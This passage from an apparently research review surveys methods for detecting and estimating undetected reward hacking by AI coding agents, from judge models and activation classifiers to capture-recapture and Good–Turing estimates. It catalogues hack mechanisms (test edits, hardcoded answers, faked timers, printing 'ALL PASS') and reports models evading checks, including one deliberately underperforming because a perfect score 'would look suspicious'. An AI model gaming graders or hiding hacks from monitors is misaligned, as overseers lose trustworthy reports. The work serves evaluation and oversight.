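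Judges still did better when they compared transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 percentage points. When it read transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most hacks. Judges also got better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest transcripts in the group rose from 25% to 90%. That is encouraging for audits of real runs, where most transcripts are honest.

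The judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on categories such as modified tests, but between 0 and 0.4 on leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of style. These scores measure whether a judge names the right type of hack after detecting one, so they are only indirect evidence about recall. In their written reasoning, the judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it or because the agent had been open about what it did.

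Adding judges may not help much with these blind spots. Three of the best models on TRACE agreed about 91% of the time, although none scored above 63%. They were probably making many of the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot correct.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A detector can also use a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, so it can flag a hack before the model has finished writing. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B worked on programming problems under prompts that allowed shortcuts. The model could edit the tests in some runs and only read them in others. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs, and the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the labels from the activations.

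The table gives the share of attempted hacks each detector caught on new problems, with the threshold set to allow a fixed rate of false alarms. The last column includes only runs that passed the visible tests.

| Detector | All runs, 0.1% false alarms | All runs, 1% | Editable tests, 1% | Read-only tests, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and features of the final files | 91.8% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
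| Activations only | 79.1% | 92.0% | 70.9% | 100% |
| Words in the final files | 70.9% | 83.4% | 66.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge of the final files | 48.0% | 68.4% | 6.2% | 99.2% |

When the agent could edit the tests, nearly all of its hacks were test edits. When the tests were read-only, it hardcoded answers or added special cases for the visible inputs. The last row therefore gives the judge's approximate recall for each type of hack, about 6% for test edits and 99% for shortcuts in the solution. If, hypothetically, 90% of a model's hacks were test edits, the judge's coverage would be 0.9 × 6.2% + 0.1 × 99.2%, or about 16%. If only 10% were test edits, it would be about 90%.

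The 99.3% in the first row applies to only four types of hack: tampering with tests, hardcoding answers, special-casing inputs and bypassing the evaluation, for example by printing "ALL PASS". Jiang and colleagues note that their environment gave the agent no way to alter files outside its workspace, mislead a language model acting as grader, or exploit timeouts and caches. Their labels also cover only the final files, so they leave out any hack that the agent later undid.

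Even among the four types, a detector can have high overall recall while missing every hack of one type. Only 89 of roughly 34,000 labelled hacks were evaluation bypasses, so a detector that missed all of them could still have an overall recall above 99%.

Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on types of hack they had not been trained on. They report AUC, the chance that a hack gets a higher score than an honest run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers not trained on shortcuts in the solution still detected them with an AUC of 0.99, but for classifiers not trained on test tampering, the AUC on that type was only 0.76–0.82. In a separate environment, the activation-only classifier from the table fell to 0.63, while another version reached 0.92. Activations therefore contain some general evidence of hacking, but a detector's recall on familiar types can't be assumed to hold for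 new ones.

The labels used in training also affect what a classifier recognises. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful hacks as positive, six of seven detectors usually scored attempted hacks in editable-test runs below honest runs. Most of those attempts had failed, so they were labelled honest in the training data.

### Combining detectors

Evaluators can reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, counted a submission as a hack only if it met all three of these conditions:

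- It contains one of three known mechanisms: ending the test program early, returning an object that equals everything, or adding a configuration file that changes failures to passes.
- It passes the ordinary, lenient tests.
- It fails a stricter evaluator that runs the solution directly and blocks all three mechanisms.

A submission that contains a known mechanism may not be a hack, because the code may never run or the solution may be correct anyway. An honest submission can also fail the stricter evaluator for unrelated reasons, so neither sign is sufficient alone. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 submissions that met all the conditions and found that every one was a hack, so the true share of false alarms among such submissions is probably below 1%.

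The study did not report a similar check of the submissions that the rule cleared. Some of these were certainly hacks, since the Qwen models passed the strict evaluator mainly by hardcoding test cases. The strict evaluator used the same test inputs as the lenient one, so hardcoded answers passed both. A flag from the rule is therefore good evidence of a hack, but the rule will undercount hacks for any model that often hardcodes.

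Gomez used the opposite rule and counted a run as a hack if either of two detectors flagged it. GPT-4o judged the final code, and an automatic audit checked for changes to the test files. The audit catches edits that leave no trace in the submitted solution, and the judge can catch hardcoded answers. However, a false alarm from either detector is also counted as a hack. For example, the audit flags any edit to the tests, even if the agent's solution is correct and the test was wrong, which could well happen on Gomez's faulty problems.

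If two detectors make independent errors, the effect of combining them is simple to calculate. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A alone | 80% | 2% |
| Detector B alone | 70% | 3% |
| Either one flags the run | 94% | 4.9% |
| Both flag the run | 56% | 0.06% |

Suppose two detectors miss 20% and 30% of hacks, and their errors are independent. Under the "either" rule, which flags a hack if at least one detector does, both must miss a hack for it to go unflagged, which happens in 20% × 30% = 6% of cases. Under the "both" rule, recall is 80% × 70% = 56%. Real detectors rarely make independent errors. Two similar judges may miss the same hacks, in which case the "either" rule adds little. If neither detector recognises a type of hack, recall on that type is zero under both rules.

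Kim and colleagues' two-stage search also counts a hack only when both detectors flag it, because the judges reviewed only runs that the patterns had matched. This saves money, but the judges can't recover a hack that the patterns missed. CAISI's broad first pass and Gabor and colleagues' review of anything that any detector flagged are better suited to finding new types of hack, but they require more reading.

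### Correcting for false alarms

When hacks are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly honest runs. Suppose that 1% of runs are hacks, and that a detector flags 90% of hacks and 2% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 hacks and 198 of the 9,900 honest runs. It therefore flags 288 runs, about 2.9% of the total, and only 31% of the flagged runs are hacks. If 20% of runs were hacks, about 92% of the runs flagged by the same detector would be hacks.

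False alarms also hide changes in the true rate. If hacking fell by half, from 1% to 0.5%, the flagged share would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%. A model that never hacked would still have a flagged share of 2%.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their usual solution, the Rogan–Gladen correction, works for hacks too:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

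In the example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, the correct rate. The result would be negative if the detector happened to flag fewer than 2% of runs.

The correction depends on the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of hacks it catches, and both can change with the setting. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold of their activation-only classifier to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, at which it caught 92% of hacks. When they removed "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" from the prompt in the editable-test environment, the same threshold flagged 3.0% of honest runs and caught 82% of hacks. If 1% of runs were hacks under the new prompt, the classifier would flag about 3.8% of all runs. An evaluator who applied the correction with the original 1% and 92% would estimate a hack rate of 3.1%, about three times the true rate.

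Unknown hack types cause an error in the other direction. The recall in the formula has to be the detector's recall on all hacks in the sample, but evaluators can measure it only on the types they know about. Suppose that 2% of runs are hacks, that half of these belong to a type the detector never recognises, and that its recall on the other half is 90%. Its overall recall is then 45%, and with a false alarm rate of 2% it flags 2.86% of runs. An evaluator who uses 90% as the recall gets a corrected hack rate of 0.98%, less than half the true rate.

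The flagged share in that example is almost the same as in the first (2.86% against 2.88%), although there are twice as many hacks. Reading every flagged run would remove the false alarms but would not reveal the extra hacks, which are all among the runs that the detector cleared. In both examples, it would confirm about 90 hacks per 10,000 runs.

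## Estimating the hacks nobody found

To estimate how many hacks a detector misses, evaluators need evidence beyond its flags. One approach is the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch later. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably held about a quarter of the fish in the lake. Evaluators can treat the hacks flagged by two detectors as the two catches.

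### Two detectors on the same runs

METR published the counts needed for one such estimate but did not make the estimate. It searched a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with both of its detectors, the language-model monitor and the high-score rule. Together they found five hacks: two found by both detectors, two found only by the monitor, and one found only by the rule.

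If the two detectors find n₁ and n₂ hacks, and m of these are the same, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For METR's counts, this gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The monitor found two of the three hacks that the rule found, which suggests a recall of two thirds, so the four hacks it found in all would be two thirds of a total of six. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is less biased for small samples and gives about 5.7. By either estimate, the two detectors together missed about one hack.

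Five hacks are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the monitor had missed one of the two shared hacks, METR would still have found five, but the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would have been nine. If there had been 20 hacks, two detectors that found four and three of them at random would still have at least two in common about 9% of the time. METR concluded only that its counts might be a significant underestimate.

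The formula also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to find a hack whether or not the rule found it. This table uses invented numbers to show what happens when that is false. Each row has 100 hacks, 50 of each kind, and each detector finds 50 of the 100.

| How the detectors differ | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their misses are unrelated | 25 | 75 | 100 |
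| Both find 80% of blatant hacks and 20% of subtle ones | 34 | 66 | 74 |
| One finds 80% of test edits and 20% of hardcoded answers, the other the reverse | 16 | 84 | 156 |

The estimate is too low when detectors miss the same hacks, because the sets they catch overlap more than they would by chance, and too high when detectors specialise in different hacks, because the sets overlap less. Adding 100 hacks of a type that neither detector recognises would double the true total to 200 without changing any number in the table.

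METR's two methods are probably most like the second row. Code that fakes a running time of almost zero gets an extreme score and is also fairly easy to spot in a transcript. The high-score rule can't find failed hacks, so the estimate includes them only to the extent that the monitor finds them.

Two language models would probably share even more of their misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If two judges with that correlation each found 60 of 100 hacks, they would find about 75 between them, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 79. An evaluator would conclude that the two judges had missed about 5 hacks, when they had missed about 25. The nine judges were not looking for reward hacking, so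 the correlation for hacks could be different. More varied judges may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that differences in model family, prompt style and training did not eliminate shared errors.

Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects a code review missed, counting each inspector's findings as one catch. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to count citations between mathematical results with two searches, one for the results' labels and one for their names. An author needs only one of the two to cite a result, so the searches had few matches in common, and this small overlap inflated the estimate.

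Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of reward hacks. The closest work, Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), used the method to count actions missing from an AI agent's logs. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions, shut down parts of the logging system for 15 to 45 seconds, and compared the estimates with a complete ledger. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs when the estimate used two activity logs and a record of the environment's final state, but in only 10 when it used the two logs alone. Those two logs lost records in the same outages, so the estimates based only on them were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353.

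In Theodoro's simulations, the estimate also failed without any sign in its output. In one case, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval barely widened, but it contained the true count less than a fifth of the time. Theodoro therefore recommends checking the design of the logging system rather than trusting the estimate. At least two logs should record each route an action can take, and one source should differ in kind from the others. For reward hacking, each hack type would need at least two detectors that can recognise it from different evidence, such as a file watcher and a judge. Evaluators can check this only for the hack types they know about.

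### The chance that the next hack is a new type

Good–Turing estimation estimates the probability that the next detected hack will be of a type nobody has seen yet. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of hacks seen. In a hypothetical example where evaluators have found 60 hacks and six types appear exactly once, the chance that the next detected hack is of a new type is about 6/60, or 10%.

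Six of the 60 hacks each had a type that no other hack shared, so any of those six would have introduced a new type if it had come last. The estimate assumes that the next hack will come from the same mix as the first 60.

The result depends on how evaluators define a type. If they had filed the six unusual hacks together under "other", no type would have appeared exactly once and the estimate would have been zero. Real samples of hacks are also often small. The 14 hacks in Gabor and colleagues' EvilGenie were 13 hardcoded answers and one edited testing script, so the estimate of 1/14, or 7%, rests on a single hack.

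*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same estimator for facts missing from training data, and reviews a formal guarantee on its error. With 60 observed hacks, the estimate is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within about 67 percentage points of the truth, which is too wide a margin to be useful when the estimate is 10%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 2,600 hacks. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual error will usually be much smaller.

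Good–Turing also covers only the hacks that a detector can find. If the detector never recognises hacks that mislead an AI grader, for example, it will record none of them, however common they are. An estimate that 2% of hacks belong to unseen types would then apply only to hacks the detector can recognise. The estimate may also become invalid when developers penalise the known types, because the model may switch to other hacks.

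*STADS* (2018) applies the method to fuzzing, which tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. It treats each new path through the program as a new species. The method is safer to use there because the testing tool records new paths automatically, whereas a new type of hack may look like a legitimate success. In machine learning, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate how much of a system's real use falls in situations with too little data. No published study appears to apply Good–Turing to reward hacks.

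### Reading unflagged runs at random

Evaluators can also look for missed hacks by reading a random sample of the runs that the detector cleared. This is the only one of these methods that can find a type of hack that no detector recognises. In the two earlier examples of 10,000 runs, the detector flagged almost the same share but missed 10 hacks in one and 110 in the other. If evaluators read 300 of the unflagged runs, they would have a 73% chance of finding no hacks in the first example. In the second, they would find three or four on average, with only a 3% chance of finding none.

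Finding no hacks in a small sample of unflagged runs doesn't show that the detector missed few. With no hacks in 300 runs, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs could still be hacks. That would be about 97 hacks, more than the 90 that the detector found. To show that it had missed at most 10, evaluators would have to read about 2,500 runs without finding a hack. At 20 minutes per transcript (an invented figure), this would take over 800 hours. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack, evaluators need to read about 300 runs if 1% of the unflagged runs are hacks, but about 30,000 if 0.01% are. *HERALD* (2026), a study of rewards for search agents, reports a zero count well. Two attacks on the reward never succeeded on 593 questions, and the paper gives the upper limit, 0.50%, instead of calling the risk zero.

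Published audits of unflagged runs are much smaller than this. Thaman checked a random sample of 50. Even if none had been a hack, up to 5.8% of the unflagged runs could have been, close to the benchmark's average hack rate of 6.5%. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier on 2,752 past queries to o3 and shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random others. METR does not report separately on the random ten. Even if none of those ten had contained a hack, up to about a quarter of the remaining cases could have.

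METR (2025) released MALT, a larger collection of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts that includes 103 confirmed cases of unprompted reward hacking. It also includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without review. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be roughly 490 runs, almost five times the number of confirmed hacks. This is not an estimate of missed hacks, because the errors could involve other behaviour, such as deliberate underperformance. METR also lists its choice of runs to review among its sampling biases.

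Monitors miss some hacks that are easy for a person to see. In one case METR describes, an agent that was supposed to make a kernel faster changed the scorer's clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and stated that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

Reading random answers is an inefficient way to catch hacks. Li and colleagues tried it during training on LeetCode problems, checking random answers that had passed the weak grader and penalising the hacks they found. By the end, the model hacked in 46–56% of its answers, about the same as with no audits (53%). Audits that targeted the groups of answers where hacking was most rewarded eliminated it within about ten steps, under the same penalty and budget rule. But the share of hacks in a targeted sample is a poor estimate of their overall share.

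Evaluators can read more of the suspicious runs and still get a fair estimate if they know each run's chance of selection and weight the results to match. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) does this for online content, using a model's risk scores to choose what to check. The approach is less useful for unrecognised hacks, which tend to have low risk scores. In an invented example, evaluators divide 9,700 unflagged runs into the 1,000 most suspicious and the other 8,700, and read 150 from each group. They find six hacks in the suspicious sample, so that group probably contains about 40. They find none in the other sample, but the 8,700 runs it came from could still contain about 174.

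All of this assumes that the reader recognises a hack on seeing it. METR found that this sometimes takes careful reading of the code and familiarity with the task, and worries that people may become less reliable at it as models improve. Moya and colleagues prove a related limit for a monitor that has only the training record, which includes the automatic checker's verdicts but no independent evidence of which answers are correct. The monitor cannot tell whether the accepted answers are all correct or include hacks, because the record looks the same in both cases. An audit is therefore useful only if the reader has some evidence that the checker lacks, such as a stricter test or knowledge of what the task was for.

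### Planted hacks and held-out types

Evaluators can estimate how many hacks a detector misses by planting known hacks in the runs it checks. In an invented example, the detector flags 40 of 50 planted hacks, along with 20 real ones. Its recall on the planted hacks is 80%, so the estimated number of real hacks is 20/0.8, or 25. This estimate is right only if real hacks are as easy to detect as the planted ones.

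It is often doubtful that a detector's recall on planted hacks matches its recall on real ones. METR found that asking models to reward hack did not work very well, and that its prompted examples of misbehaviour were often obvious. A detector will probably catch a larger share of such examples than of real hacks. Planted hacks also belong to types that somebody has already thought of.

Evaluators can better estimate how a detector will handle an unfamiliar type of hack by building the detector with some of the known types and measuring its recall on the others. Djinn, EleutherAI's set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, is well suited to this. It has a vulnerable checker for each exploit, as well as a secure checker. A solution that passes the vulnerable checker but fails the secure one is probably a hack, so evaluators don't need a judge to label it. Some of these solutions, though,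 are honest attempts with bugs that the vulnerable checker doesn't catch.

EleutherAI intends to use djinn to test monitoring methods, but nobody appears to have published a test of a detector on held-out djinn types. EleutherAI did fine-tune models on 13 types and test them on the other 13, but this measured only how readily the models took up unfamiliar exploits.

Jiang and colleagues came closer when they tested their classifiers on hack types left out of training, but they had only four. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets and tests whether trained detectors transfer to datasets they have not seen. This is useful for judging a detector in a new setting, but a new dataset can differ in its tasks and transcript format as well as its hacks, so a drop in performance would not show that new hack types caused it.

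Even held-out types may closely resemble the training types. In a later split of djinn by EleutherAI, one training type and one test type both involve putting a magic string in the code to make the checker skip its tests. A detector trained to find one would probably find the other. Holding back whole families of similar exploits would be a harder and more informative test. The number of types also limits how precisely we can estimate the miss rate for new types, however many runs there are of each. If a detector missed 4 of 13 held-out types, the best guess would be that it misses about 31% of new types, but that guess is based on only 13 types, all of which researchers were able to invent.

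### Hacks too rare to observe

A model may hack so rarely that even thousands of runs contain no examples, although training could later make the hack common. Importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities by making the hack more likely and then correcting for the change. EleutherAI did this by starting the model's reasoning with words that might lead to an exploit and letting the model continue. Each resulting hack counts as p/q of a hack, where p is the chance that the model would have begun with those words itself and q is the chance that the sampling method would choose them. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the hack counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack.

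The correction works well only if the chosen opening words resemble what the model would have written. To get natural openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, had the copy write reasoning for new solutions, and used the first words of that reasoning. They tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B as it gradually learned to hack through fine-tuning, and compared the estimates with rates from ordinary sampling.

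| Checkpoint in training | Estimated hacks per million runs | Hacks per million in ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The last two estimates were above one hack per run, which is impossible and shows how noisy the method is. The method was most accurate once hacks were common enough to count directly.

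The early estimates were so low because the openings started the model thinking about exploits, while most of its early hacks contained no such reasoning. EleutherAI examined 56 hacks at checkpoint 15 and found that 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model seemed to be reasoning normally and producing exploitative code by accident. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of hacks lacked such words. The estimator is unbiased in theory, but in practice its estimates are far too low when the sampling almost never produces the most likely route to a hack.

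Changes in the estimates were more useful than the estimates themselves. Their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which the model later exceeded a 10% hack rate from the ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from control models that had not trained on exploits, and EleutherAI suspects that this made the prediction too easy. *SimHack* (2026) and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also try to predict hacking before reinforcement learning begins. Both study loopholes that the researchers had already identified, on problems with known correct answers. EleutherAI warns that in real training, a model could find an exploit that nobody is monitoring.

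## How missed exploit types distort measured progress

A detector that misses many hacks can still show an accurate trend. If it always found 60% of them, a halving of its flags would still mean that hacking had halved. The trend misleads only when the share of hacks that the detector finds changes between the two measurements. One argument predicts that this share will tend to fall when developers try to reduce hacking:

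1. Detectors recognise some types of hack much better than others.
2. Developers penalise or block the hacks that their detectors find.
3. Models can shift to types that the detectors miss.

If all of this is true, reported hacking will fall by more than actual hacking.

The size of the error follows from coverage, the share of all hacks that the detector flags. Ignoring false alarms, the number of flags equals the number of hacks times the coverage. Comparing equal numbers of runs before and after some change therefore gives

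measured ratio = true ratio × (coverage after / coverage before)

where the measured ratio is flags after divided by flags before, and the true ratio is the same for hacks.

In an invented example, a detector flags 90% of type A hacks and 20% of type B hacks. Before training, a model commits 20 type A hacks and 5 type B hacks, so the detector is expected to flag 19 of the 25, or 76%. Developers then train against the flagged hacks, and the model commits 2 type A hacks and 18 type B hacks. The detector is now expected to flag 5.4 of the 20, or 27%. Based on the flags, the developers would report a 72% fall in hacking, although the model hacks only 20% less.

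The next table keeps the 2 remaining type A hacks and varies the number of type B hacks after training.

| Type B hacks after training | All hacks | Expected flags | Measured change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2.8 | −85% | −72% |
| 18 | 20 | 5.4 | −72% | −20% |
| 23 | 25 | 6.4 | −66% | 0% |
| 86 | 88 | 19 | 0% | +252% |

In the first row, the measured fall is too large even though the model didn't replace any type A hacks with type B. Exploit migration makes this error worse, but the error occurs whenever well-recognised hacks fall by a larger proportion than the rest. It is also hard to tell from the flags how much migration took place. Between the first row and the third, the true fall shrinks from 72% to zero, while the measured fall shrinks only from 85% to 66%.

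The same formula shows how far coverage would have to drop to fully account for a reported improvement. Thaman's four fixes cut the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. If the true rate had not changed, coverage would have had to fall by 88%. A reported fall of 20% is much easier to produce by accident, since it requires coverage to drop only from 80% to 64%.

### What developers find and fix

Strong evidence shows that detectors catch some exploit types more reliably than others. With Qwen3-8B as judge, Jiang and colleagues caught about 6% of test edits and 99% of shortcuts in the solution. It is less clear that developers fix only the exploits their detectors find.

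Some of the best evidence comes from attempts to repair benchmarks. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known hacks in SWE-bench Verified, and a second model judge whether the tests worked. The second model classified 7 hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one of them was. A common problem was that the new tests rejected the hacks only because they rejected correct work too; 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference solution.

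Repairs by people also leave flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found hacks for 23 of them with a single round of attacks. Many more tasks may have been hackable before, so this doesn't show that the repairs failed. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired problems in about 30% of its tasks, but their new version fixed none of the four wrong passes that Rajan found.

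Some fixes, however, do not depend on a detector. Moving the grader out of an agent's reach blocks any hack that needs access to it, even unrecorded ones. Gomez's written policy could likewise discourage hacks that no detector in the experiment was looking for. With broad measures like these, undetected hacks may fall as fast as detected ones, so the measured fall could be about right. The argument that missed exploits distort measured progress is most convincing for narrow patches and for training that penalises whatever a particular monitor flags.

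### Do models move to other hacks?

METR warned in 2025 against training away only the hacking that people can recognise. If a monitor penalises the hacks it detects, the model is no longer rewarded for blatant hacks but still gets full reward for subtle ones. OpenAI has found that training models not to exploit tasks can lead them to cheat in ways that are harder for a monitor to detect. METR concluded that if blatant hacks stopped appearing, it would have to look more carefully before believing that the problem was gone. It suggested using the monitor to find flaws and then patching the scorer, instead of punishing the model.

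Jiang and colleagues' training experiment shows how large the resulting error could be. After they penalised a model for code that a word-based classifier flagged, only 5 of its 344 hacks scored above the classifier's midpoint. A developer who used that midpoint as the threshold would have caught 1.5% of the hacks and might have announced that hacking had almost disappeared. Writing fewer comments was enough to lower the classifier's recall, so the model didn't need a new type of hack.

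Blocking one way to hack can also change the type of hack agents use. For example, Jiang and colleagues' agents switched from editing the tests to taking shortcuts in the solution once the tests were read-only.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also provide some evidence about why a model might shift in this way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, they examined how far models' behaviour depends on what the models believe the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that aims for what its developers want behave identically whenever that is what the grader rewards.

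To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, the preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

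The experiment compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning of o3. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, which suggests it already behaved as though finishing was what counted. Reward-seeking also rose over the training run when measured on 14 coding evaluations, where the invented preferences concerned trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks.

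Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising misbehaviour in such a model may only update its beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings. The model would then drop only the hacks that lower its reward, which is what exploit migration requires. Their experiment didn't test this, since they never penalised one hack and then looked for others. The o3 checkpoints also came from a run without safety training, so they may behave quite differently from released models.

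A more hopeful interpretation of the 9% is that a model this sensitive to its grader will behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Whether penalties reduce its hacking or only make it less visible could therefore depend on how much it thinks the grader can detect.

A few documented cases suggest that models sometimes take detection into account, though they don't show how common this is. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct labels for a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's rule of inspecting unusually high scores would probably have missed that run. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Held-out tests are a much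 weaker detector if the agent can find out what they contain.

Other results suggest that models don't replace every hack they lose. Rajan cites a project in which one agent attacked the scoring programs of Terminal-Bench and another repaired them. The repairs lowered Claude Opus 5's success at cheating from 69.9% to 12.1%. If the attacker could always have found another way to cheat, its success would have stayed near 70%. The attacker was trying to cheat, so the result mainly shows that the repairs left few openings it could find.

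Li and colleagues' targeted audits eliminated hacking on LeetCode problems. The researchers counted any wrong solution that the weak grader accepted, so switching to another trick would not have hidden the hacking. In Gomez's experiment, the written policy and reporting tool reduced both hardcoded answers and test edits, so neither replaced the other.

This evidence suggests that models are most likely to switch to another hack when the penalty depends on a narrow detector and the other hack still earns reward. When a fix covers most of the available hacks, much of the measured drop in hacking is probably real.

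### When the error runs the other way

Progress can also look smaller than it is. The next table shows the results of applying three detectors to Gomez's counts, before and after the policy and the tool. The first two detectors are hypothetical, and each recognises one exploit type perfectly and misses the other.

| Detector recognises | Hacks flagged before | Hacks flagged after | Measured fall |
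|---|---|---|---|
| Test edits only | 35 | 15 | 57% |
| Hardcoded answers only | 50 | 4 | 92% |
| Both | 85 | 19 | 78% |

An evaluator who checked only for edited files would have underestimated the improvement, and one who checked only for hardcoding would have overestimated it.

When the type of hack changes, a detector can flag more hacks even though fewer occur. Suppose that making the tests read-only had halved the number of hacks in Jiang and colleagues' experiment (an invented figure). The remaining hacks would have been shortcuts in the solution, which the Qwen3-8B judge caught 99% of the time, instead of test edits, which it caught 6% of the time. The judge would therefore have flagged about eight times as many hacks.

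Counts also rise when evaluators adopt a wider detector, even if the models haven't changed. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 runs that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each run, an agent listed the requirements in the task's instructions, looked for any that the submitted code might violate, and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed. A second agent then checked that the instructions asked for the tested behaviour, without relying on the reference solution.

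Of the passing runs, 1,545 (34.4%) were refuted by at least one of these tests. The share was lowest on SWE-bench Verified (7.6%) and highest on SWE-Marathon (53.6%), though that last figure covers only 28 passing runs on two tasks. Counting the refuted runs as failures lowers the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried two other audits on the same 2,931 passing runs. One was SWE-ABS, an existing method that writes extra tests for a task before seeing any agent's work. The other was a cheaper version of their own method, which closely examines a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the rest.

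| Audit of the same 2,931 runs | Runs refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written in advance (SWE-ABS) | 248 | 8.5% |
| Tests written for each run | 1,265 | 43.2% |
| Tests from a few runs, applied to all | 1,863 | 63.6% |

Someone who used tests written in advance one year and a run-by-run audit the next would report a fivefold rise in wrong passes, even if only the audit had changed. The tests found only 9.9% of the runs that the run-by-run audit refuted, because the people writing them had to anticipate how agents would go wrong.

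The audit with the highest count isn't necessarily the best. The run-by-run audit agreed with only about half of the cheaper version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to vague instructions, which make it unclear whether a run that fails a test has broken any requirement.

The 34.4% is also not a rate of reward hacking, because many of the refuted runs look like oversights. In one, gpt-5.6-sol was asked to make a music server store the location of album artwork, but it never created the database column for it. The only graded test didn't use the database.

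In a run on another task, the same model had to count the records that a program could not move because of a conflict. The official test contained one conflict, and the submitted code always returned 1. Yao and colleagues call this reward hacking but make no claim about intent, since the instructions could be read as asking for something similar. A third case is harder to excuse. The test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another, so the agent's code shrank the first file by cutting off its end, which left it unusable.

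Two audits of DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, show how much such a figure depends on the auditor. In Rajan's audit, a language model judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) to be wrong, while Yao and colleagues refuted 1,240 of 2,848 passing runs (43.5%). The samples differed, but the almost fifty-fold gap probably comes mostly from what each audit counted as wrong.

One rule in Yao and colleagues' method could also hide a hack as it becomes more common. If more than half of the models usually fail to meet a requirement that the instructions imply but don't state, the method treats this as a fault in the instructions and doesn't refute the runs. That is sensible when the requirement is unclear, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also understand a requirement and skip it because no test rewards it. As an invented example, suppose two of six models skip an implied requirement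 this year and four skip it next year. The method would refute the offending runs this year but none next year.

Meerkat's wider search, along with the different denominators, may explain part of the gap between its 3.4% cheating rate on Cybench and CAISI's 0.3%. For CAISI, Hamin and Edelman found four runs in which an agent solved a challenge using an answer from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The Meerkat audit searched public transcripts and grouped similar runs, which can reveal cheating that isn't obvious from any single transcript.

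### Claude Fable 5.2 on planted tests

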